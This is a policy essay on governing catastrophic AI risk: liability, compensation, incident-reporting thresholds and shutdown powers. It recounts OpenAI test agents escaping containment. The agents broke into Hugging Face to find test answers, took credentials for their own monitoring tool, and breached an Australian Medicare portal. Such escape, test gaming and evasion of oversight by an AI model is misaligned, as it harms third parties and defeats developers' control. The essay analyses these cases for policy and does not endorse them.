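HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims filed from 2010 to June 1, 2026, nearly all of them over COVID-19. HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, had decided 8,004 of them. It found 149 eligible and had paid 90. Almost three-quarters of the 7,855 refusals were for late filing or missing medical records, so in those cases officials never decided whether the product had caused the injury.

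KFF counted 81 payments totalling a little over $13 million, of which three made up about $10 million. Most were for less than $10,000. The total is low partly because serious vaccine injuries are rare. But the separate programme for routine vaccines has paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to HRSA (2026). That programme has judges, pays claimants' lawyers and presumes that certain injuries came from the vaccine.

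CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July that the health department planned to propose a list of presumed COVID-19 countermeasure injuries in November 2026. In CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, law professor Dorit Reiss supports a bill that would move claims for these injuries to the compensation programme for routine vaccines. The PREP Act seems to have protected the supply of vaccines much better than it has protected the few people they injured.

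The immunity would not help an AI developer whose model helped an attacker, because the Act protects those who supply countermeasures. The developer would face ordinary negligence claims, and each family would have to show that the model's help made a difference.

### What 100,000 deaths come to

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it would prevent. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million.

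Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life partly from real choices, such as workers taking dangerous jobs for extra pay. The Department of Health and Human Services now uses $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million. The $9.1 million behind the Pulse nightclub calculation was DOT's figure for 2012.

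Valued at $14.1 million each, 100,000 deaths come to $1.41 trillion. That is more than the total capital of American property and casualty insurers, which was $1.30 trillion by mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). Using the low and high estimates of the value per death, the total is $660 billion or $2.15 trillion. COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, twelve times as many people as in this example.

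The comparison gives a sense of scale, but nobody would owe $1.41 trillion. The figure is based on what people would pay beforehand for a slightly smaller risk of death. Someone who would pay $141 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not agree to certain death for $14.1 million, and could not use the money after dying. Compensation goes to surviving relatives, and American courts usually base it on losses such as earnings and companionship.

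Congress's fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid families an average of about $2 million per death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $200 billion. This is a better estimate of what a liable company might have to pay, and it is still about one and a half times the cash that Anthropic held in mid-2026. Hospital bills and business losses would add to the total.

The value of a statistical life is more useful before a disaster. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 1,000. It would prevent 100 deaths a year on average, so it would be worth up to $1.41 billion a year. That calculation requires probabilities, which are largely guesswork for biological attacks. Even where the risks are better understood, agencies don't always use the method. EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules,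 and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) calls the agency's reasons unsupported.

### What AI adds to the risk

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

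Around 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7 percent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 25 percent less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely.

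These results show that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in two months. They are weak evidence about people who already have training, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. Some past attackers had training. Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, had decades of experience and a government laboratory. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 made nobody ill. AI would matter most if it helped groups like Aum Shinrikyo succeed.

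Developers' own judgements are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. Treating a model as having reached a threshold is a precaution and does not prove that it could help someone build a weapon.

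In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The company that decides whether a threshold has been reached also loses sales if its safeguards block legitimate biologists.

### Whether liability comes too late

The threat of lawsuits can make companies more careful even though no award brings back the dead, as it does with carmakers and faulty brakes. The fact that death is irreversible therefore doesn't show that liability cannot work for mass deaths, which is one argument for early government action. Liability works fairly well for cars because fatal crashes are frequent enough for companies and insurers to learn from, and because a carmaker can usually pay the damages.

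Biological disasters lack both conditions, and it is hard to establish who caused them. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment, not for the disease itself. China did not take part in the case and has not paid. An attacker who expects to die, or who works for a government, has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

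An AI developer has assets to lose. Suppose courts would award the full $1.41 trillion for 100,000 deaths, and the developer is worth at least that much, as Anthropic was at its share sale. If victims had only a one in ten chance of proving their case, the safeguard worth $1.41 billion a year to society would be worth $141 million a year to the developer. If awards were also limited to $2 million per death, it would be worth $20 million a year. That would still pay for a good deal of testing, so liability is worth keeping, but a developer guided by liability alone would turn down many safeguards that society should want.

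The argument that liability comes too late is much stronger for compensation. If the responsible party is unknown, dead or out of money, victims' families get whatever the state decides to give them, which for COVID-19 was mostly help with funeral costs.

The state therefore has to do much of its work before anyone falls ill. It can control access to dangerous pathogens, watch for unusual outbreaks, stock vaccines and test AI models before release. These measures need money and legal powers that developers and insurers lack. They also help against natural diseases, so the spending is useful even if no AI-assisted attack happens.

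But officials can also delay a response. In February 2020 the coronavirus test that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to public laboratories was faulty, and federal rules kept most hospital laboratories from using their own until February 29. South Korea had approved a private company's test on February 4 and was soon testing thousands of people a day. The American government had the authority to bring in private laboratories just as early, but did not use it and lost more than three weeks.

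## AI agents acting beyond their operators' instructions

When an AI agent does something its operators never asked for, the company running it can often see more and act faster than any government, because the model runs on computers the company controls. In an epidemic, by contrast, the state has most of the powers a response needs. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of a technology company and an Australian government agency.

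### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In mid-July its security team found an intruder in its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent that took many thousands of actions, spread through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal data and login credentials. The company closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. When it published the disclosure, it did not yet know whose model the agent was using.

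Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI says its security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

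OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report, which says that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff on call decided that the test could continue, and Hugging Face found the intruder a little over two weeks after the alarm. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Even an honest developer may therefore give officials a wrong account of what its agents are doing.

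Hugging Face did its own clean-up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million in computing power for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He did not sue, and by late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request. The sum is a third of the insurance cover OpenAI can reportedly get, so OpenAI could probably have afforded it. The incident also disrupted OpenAI, which paused some work and delayed the release of its Astra model.

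### Ninety-two days in Australia

Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

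OpenAI's security team found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had recorded it by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days, 83 in total, to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived, 92 days after the break-in.

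OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Services Australia's staff checked and repaired the portal, so taxpayers paid for at least that work. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, and that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. On August 11, a month before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published advice on AI agents that take unintended shortcuts.

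### Whether ordinary cyber law is enough

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who says the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that other security experts blame OpenAI's failure to contain the test. If they are right, a company ran a dangerous test without containing it properly, and existing law on negligence and hacking can deal with that.

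The sceptics are right that these incidents were not very serious. Hugging Face stopped its intruder with its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and neither incident came close to that. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control events into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Both break-ins look like deviations.

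Ordinary law fits the incidents less well. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Data breach laws mostly make the organisation that held the data notify people, but it cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The law firm Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) lists liability and notification among the questions the Hugging Face case raises. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had also targeted a wiki until Reuters reported it. The company then argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

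The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause, since a misconfigured test is one company's mistake and an escaping machine is a problem for the whole field. American oil spill law avoids that argument by requiring the person in charge of a ship or well to report a spill immediately, and by making the responsible party pay for the clean-up whether or not it was careless. A similar rule for AI agents could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare break-in and its email to Australia, even if no engineer was to blame. It would have done little about the 54 days before that unless it also required developers to review their agents' activity promptly, because a company cannot report a break-in it has not found.

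### What an emergency response would need

eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that the victim of an intrusion sees only what happens on its own systems, while the company running the agent holds the fuller record. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events but still could not tell whose agent had broken in, and it had no power to make OpenAI hand over the rest of the record. The state does have that power, and in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

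A duty to notify also needs someone to receive the notice. If Australian law had only required OpenAI to tell the government, the email to the public inbox might have satisfied it, and the last nine days of delay would still have occurred. A contact point staffed around the clock, with a direct line to the cyber coordinator, would have helped more. California already requires large developers to report loss-of-control incidents, though the effect of such a rule depends heavily on its reporting threshold.

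*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill in the US House that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps. The triggers would include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

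The bill would fine developers up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A developer with the cash that Anthropic held in mid-2026 could pay that for almost 18 years, so the fine would be effective mainly against companies that already intended to obey. The article also describes the power to issue these orders as applying to deployed models. A law limited to those would not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

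Officials can sometimes adapt older powers to AI. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call (2026).

Anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know which system to stop and whether it has stopped, and the people who know this are mostly the developer's own engineers. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested one of the two OpenAI models, and OpenAI brought in the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess what the models had done. These groups can check a developer's account, but they cannot switch off its models. Stopping a model also does not repair the computers it has damaged, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its own.

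Responders may also need reliable access to AI tools. When Hugging Face's staff submitted the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its cyber tools. A government could arrange the same access for its emergency teams in advance.

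### Plans for a system that resists

Planning for worse incidents is fairly new. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the American government could detect and prepare for AI emergencies, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. Loss of control was one of their three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that governments and developers build a stronger safety culture. RAND has also run an exercise four times in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to an AI crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

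*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for what to do after people lose control of AI systems. It distinguishes accidents, such as many agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, from cases where a system works against its operators. Breaking the connection between the systems ends an accident, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the one that stopped futures trading for five seconds in 2010. If a system is working against its operators, officials need measures they can escalate because the system will adapt.

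| Severity | Accident | System working against its operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, controls on computing | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international help |
| Highest | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Switching off power and production |

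Only a government could order most of the measures in the middle and bottom rows, and cloud companies, network operators and utilities would have to carry them out. The last step, blacking out a large region, could do as much damage as the disaster it is meant to stop. It would cause something like the Lloyd's scenario, with its estimated loss of $243 billion, and officials might have to order it on evidence that came mainly from the developer. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to make food, medicine and power supplies more resilient first. That would reduce the harm from a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one when necessary.

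China has gone further than most governments in deciding who handles an AI emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's emergency planning lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, drafted a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and finalized it in September 2025. Chinese officials therefore do not have to argue during an incident about whether a software failure counts as a disaster, as American officials might under the Stafford Act. They would still need engineers who understand the model, however, and would have little power over a developer in California.

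### When the developer cannot or will not help

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the developer had money and most of the means, and it eventually cooperated. A developer that defies a shutdown order still needs chips, electricity and a network connection, which other companies often supply. A government could order a cloud provider to cut the developer off, and the provider could do this without understanding the model. But hospitals and banks that use the same developer's models would lose access to them too. Officials might well hesitate to do that because of a research prototype, unless the provider could cut off only that system.

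A bankrupt developer's models would probably stop running once nobody paid for the computing, which might make containment easier. The investigation would be harder because the engineers would be looking for other jobs and creditors might want to sell the weights. The state would have to pay any engineers it needed, much as California paid to clean the gardens around Exide's plant, and then try to recover the cost from whatever was left of the company.

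A government can do little when an AI agent's developer is abroad. Australia could restrict OpenAI's business within its borders, but it would need American help to shut down the company's data centres in the United States. The taskforce it set up after the Medicare breach and the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027 would not change that. Australian experts quoted in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* want the country to have better control of its own AI. That might help Australia investigate an incident, but it would not let officials stop another country's agent. Gruetzemacher expects that a serious case would require governments either to coordinate or to violate each other's sovereignty.

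Copies of a model are the hardest case, because the weights are a computer file that anyone who obtains it can run on suitable machines. Once thieves or the public have the file, the developer can no longer shut the model down, even if a government orders it to. Responders would have to find and clean the machines one by one, with help from cloud companies in several countries. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might also leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, and would start again if officials restored the networks before finding them. Developers cannot recall a model once they release it for anyone to download, and Hugging Face could turn to one of these models in July because no company could refuse.

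## Legal thresholds for AI catastrophes

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell short of the threshold at which companies must report to the state, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That threshold depends mostly on deaths, injuries and very large property losses, and the break-in hurt nobody.

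A legal threshold can trigger a duty to report, a power to intervene or a right to payment. An unnecessary report takes up some of a company's staff time, but an unnecessary shutdown order could take away a service that hospitals rely on. A right to payment needs a definition precise enough to avoid a six-year lawsuit like Merck's. The same threshold is unlikely to suit all three, but "50 people or $1 billion" now appears both in laws about reporting and in a proposal about blocking models.

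### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition covers models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. It also covers models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

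Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and the numerical thresholds apply only to this kind. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights each count if they cause any death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

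The office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This aim is reasonable because officials who receive thousands of routine reports may overlook a serious one.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and numbers. The New York State Senate's text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has happened. It doesn't count a fall in share values as damage, and it gives victims no new right to sue. The original bill set the threshold at 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Amendments in 2026 also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

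Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition virtually identical to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law is the first to require yearly independent audits of developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California and Illinois put their emergency managers in charge, while New York chose its financial regulator, which would have to pass on any urgent report.

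### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no numerical threshold for these harms.

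The definition is much less clear about harm that injures nobody. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it when they added rules for general-purpose models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026). "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the Hugging Face break-in would not count. The European Commission's guidelines do include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act also may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

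OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare break-in in Australia.

### Proposals for a power to intervene

The three state laws give officials information but no power to stop a model. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered agencies to draft stronger rules, reviving a shutdown idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, released in November, include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even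 stronger*). On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). None of these proposals is law yet, and Newsom's successor takes office in January.

Anthropic has proposed using California's thresholds to limit when the federal government could block an AI model. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model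 evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Anthropic's spokesperson called these "sensible policies", but the draft would also override some state AI laws, and the company would benefit from a high threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He has a point, because the Commerce Department did not have to predict 50 casualties when it used export controls in June to block access to new Anthropic models. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according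 to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Three other federal proposals leave more to officials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, even if nobody had predicted any harm. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule comes closest to a right to payment,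 but victims would still have to prove their case and find a developer able to pay.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it off | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident; some smaller incidents | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The same | Report within 72 hours |
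| Illinois safety act | Starts January 2027 | Virtually the same definition of catastrophic risk | Reporting duties; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force | A "serious incident", such as one death | Report without undue delay |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Federal order to slow or shut down a model |
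| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Government can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of an advanced model | Developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Bill and discussion draft | A model that the government considers dangerous | Government can block it |

### A test on ten incidents

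*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents.

An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the rules exclude the subject, as they may for military uses. The assessor escalates immediately if AI helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control of the model, even if nobody has been harmed yet. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause and judges the type and severity of the harm, counting related incidents together. The last three criteria are whether the incident is spreading across borders, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness elsewhere.

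The researchers escalated five incidents, put two on alert and discarded three. The five were a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, two Russian disinformation operations and a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. The alerts were for an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and for an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged ricin plot, which they dropped because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

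These results don't measure accuracy, because the same people wrote the criteria and judged the incidents. The deepfakes and the psychological harm never reached "severe" in any category of the written scale, so escalating them took some judgement. The study is more useful for the four design patterns it identifies as causing laws to miss incidents.

Many laws apply only after harm is confirmed, but a developer may discover that thieves have copied its model's weights and never learn whom they hurt. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report any case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread.

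Laws also tend to judge each incident alone. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image would rank low on a severity scale, but together they were plainly serious.

Some legal tests, such as "serious harm to a person's health", are too vague for a developer to apply to its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to understand, but they exclude moderately severe harm, such as psychological harm to 10,000 users from a breach.

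Finally, most rules cover events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating this as an incident would keep an alert in force permanently, but ignoring it would miss a large harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest issuing an alert when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor their fraud losses.

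The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, already adds up related incidents. A firm must treat smaller technology failures as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Those criteria include affecting more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, causing more than 24 hours of disruption, affecting at least two member states and causing losses above €100,000. SB 53's damage threshold is roughly 10,000 times DORA's loss threshold. DORA can use low thresholds partly because firms report to regulators who already supervise them.

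### Four invented cases

Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and stops a payment network for two days, which costs businesses $900 million. Nobody is hurt, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it. Even a $1.1 billion loss might not have to be reported, because it is unclear whether lost sales are "damage to, or loss of, property". If the developer is rich and clearly liable, victims may not need public money, but officials should still want to know that an agent escaped.

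In the second case, AI agents carry out ten linked cyberattacks that cost $200 million each. The $2 billion total crosses the threshold only if the whole campaign counts as "a single incident". An earlier version of the bill referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A developer could argue that lawmakers dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" so that attacks would be counted separately. If human criminals closely directed the attacks, the definition would exclude the attacks regardless of how much damage they did. DORA would not combine attacks on ten different banks either, since each firm adds up only its own incidents, but each bank's losses would far exceed the €100,000 threshold.

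In the third case, a model helps someone make a contagious pathogen, and 40 people die. This falls short of the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, though serious injuries to eleven others would bring the total to 51. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only incidents that already qualify. If the number of victims doubled every five days, it would take about four weeks to go from one to more than 50. European law would require a report after the first death, if the developer knew about it.

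In the last case, AI-run scams take $5 billion from a million people over a year, an average of $5,000 each. Theft by deception is on California's list, but no single theft comes close to $1 billion. The dropped word "scheme" would have suited this case. The scams would also fall outside the definition if criminals supervised the software.

| Case | Over California's line? | "Serious incident" in the EU? | Is private recovery enough? |
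| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One $900 million outage | No | Unclear, since service returned | Probably, with a rich and liable developer |
| Ten linked $200 million attacks | Only if they count as one incident | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Perhaps not, if recovery firms run out of staff |
| 40 deaths from a contagious agent | Not on deaths alone | Yes | No, from the first infections |
| $5 billion fraud over a year | Probably not | Unclear | Only partly, since victims can't pursue thieves abroad |

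### What $1 billion measures

SB 53's opening findings explain why the state wants reports but not why it chose a $1 billion threshold. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft puts the threshold at harm to more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later lowered the number of people to 50 and left the dollar amount unchanged.

The threshold's two figures, 50 people and $1 billion, are roughly consistent. Together they imply $20 million per person, which is above the $14.1 million that the federal health department uses as the value of a statistical life but within the department's range. The threshold is therefore a plausible description of a very bad event.

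The $1 billion threshold doesn't match any limit of private capacity. Anthropic could pay that amount with less than 1 percent of its cash, and CrowdStrike's customers absorbed more than $5 billion, while Exide ran out of money at about $100 million. Private parties can also lack the means or authority to respond to a harm whatever its dollar value, as the single Ebola patient in Dallas showed. The threshold is a tolerable guide to which risks large developers should plan for, but a poor guide to when the state has to act.

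### Numbers or judgement

Fixed numerical thresholds let companies know the rules in advance and make it harder for officials to punish a firm they dislike. Anthropic has some reason to care about this, because the US Defense Department excluded it from military supply chains in March 2026 as a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while an appeals court in another case upheld the department's decision. LawAI warns that such a loose definition of "supply chain risk" could let officials pressure companies in many fields.

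A numerical threshold gives much less certainty when officials have to apply it before any harm happens. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1 in 50 chance of helping to kill 100,000 people over the next year. That is 2,000 expected deaths, forty times the threshold in Anthropic's draft, but a judge could reasonably decide that the risk is not "imminent". The judge would be using discretion, just as a specialist regulator would, but with less expertise.

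The numbers a legal threshold depends on can also take a long time to establish, as they did after the Jaguar Land Rover attack. Leaving the decision to officials avoids that delay, but officials can also fail to act, as they did with the American cyber response fund, which went unused.

Reporting rules can avoid both problems. LawAI recommends that California list events a developer can observe, such as theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, and require a report whether or not anyone was harmed. This would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in, if the duty applied to all of a developer's models. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it is not publicly known whether the main model in that break-in passed this threshold. A developer could also build a very capable model with less computing,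 which the law would not cover.

A test at Anthropic shows why events are a better legal trigger than damage. Between May and August 2026, one of the company's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the damage was close to zero. Anthropic reported the incident itself. A White House task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, but the detailed federal practices published a few days later are voluntary.

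The main objection to a list of reportable events is that a company could avoid reporting by not looking for them. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, and GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

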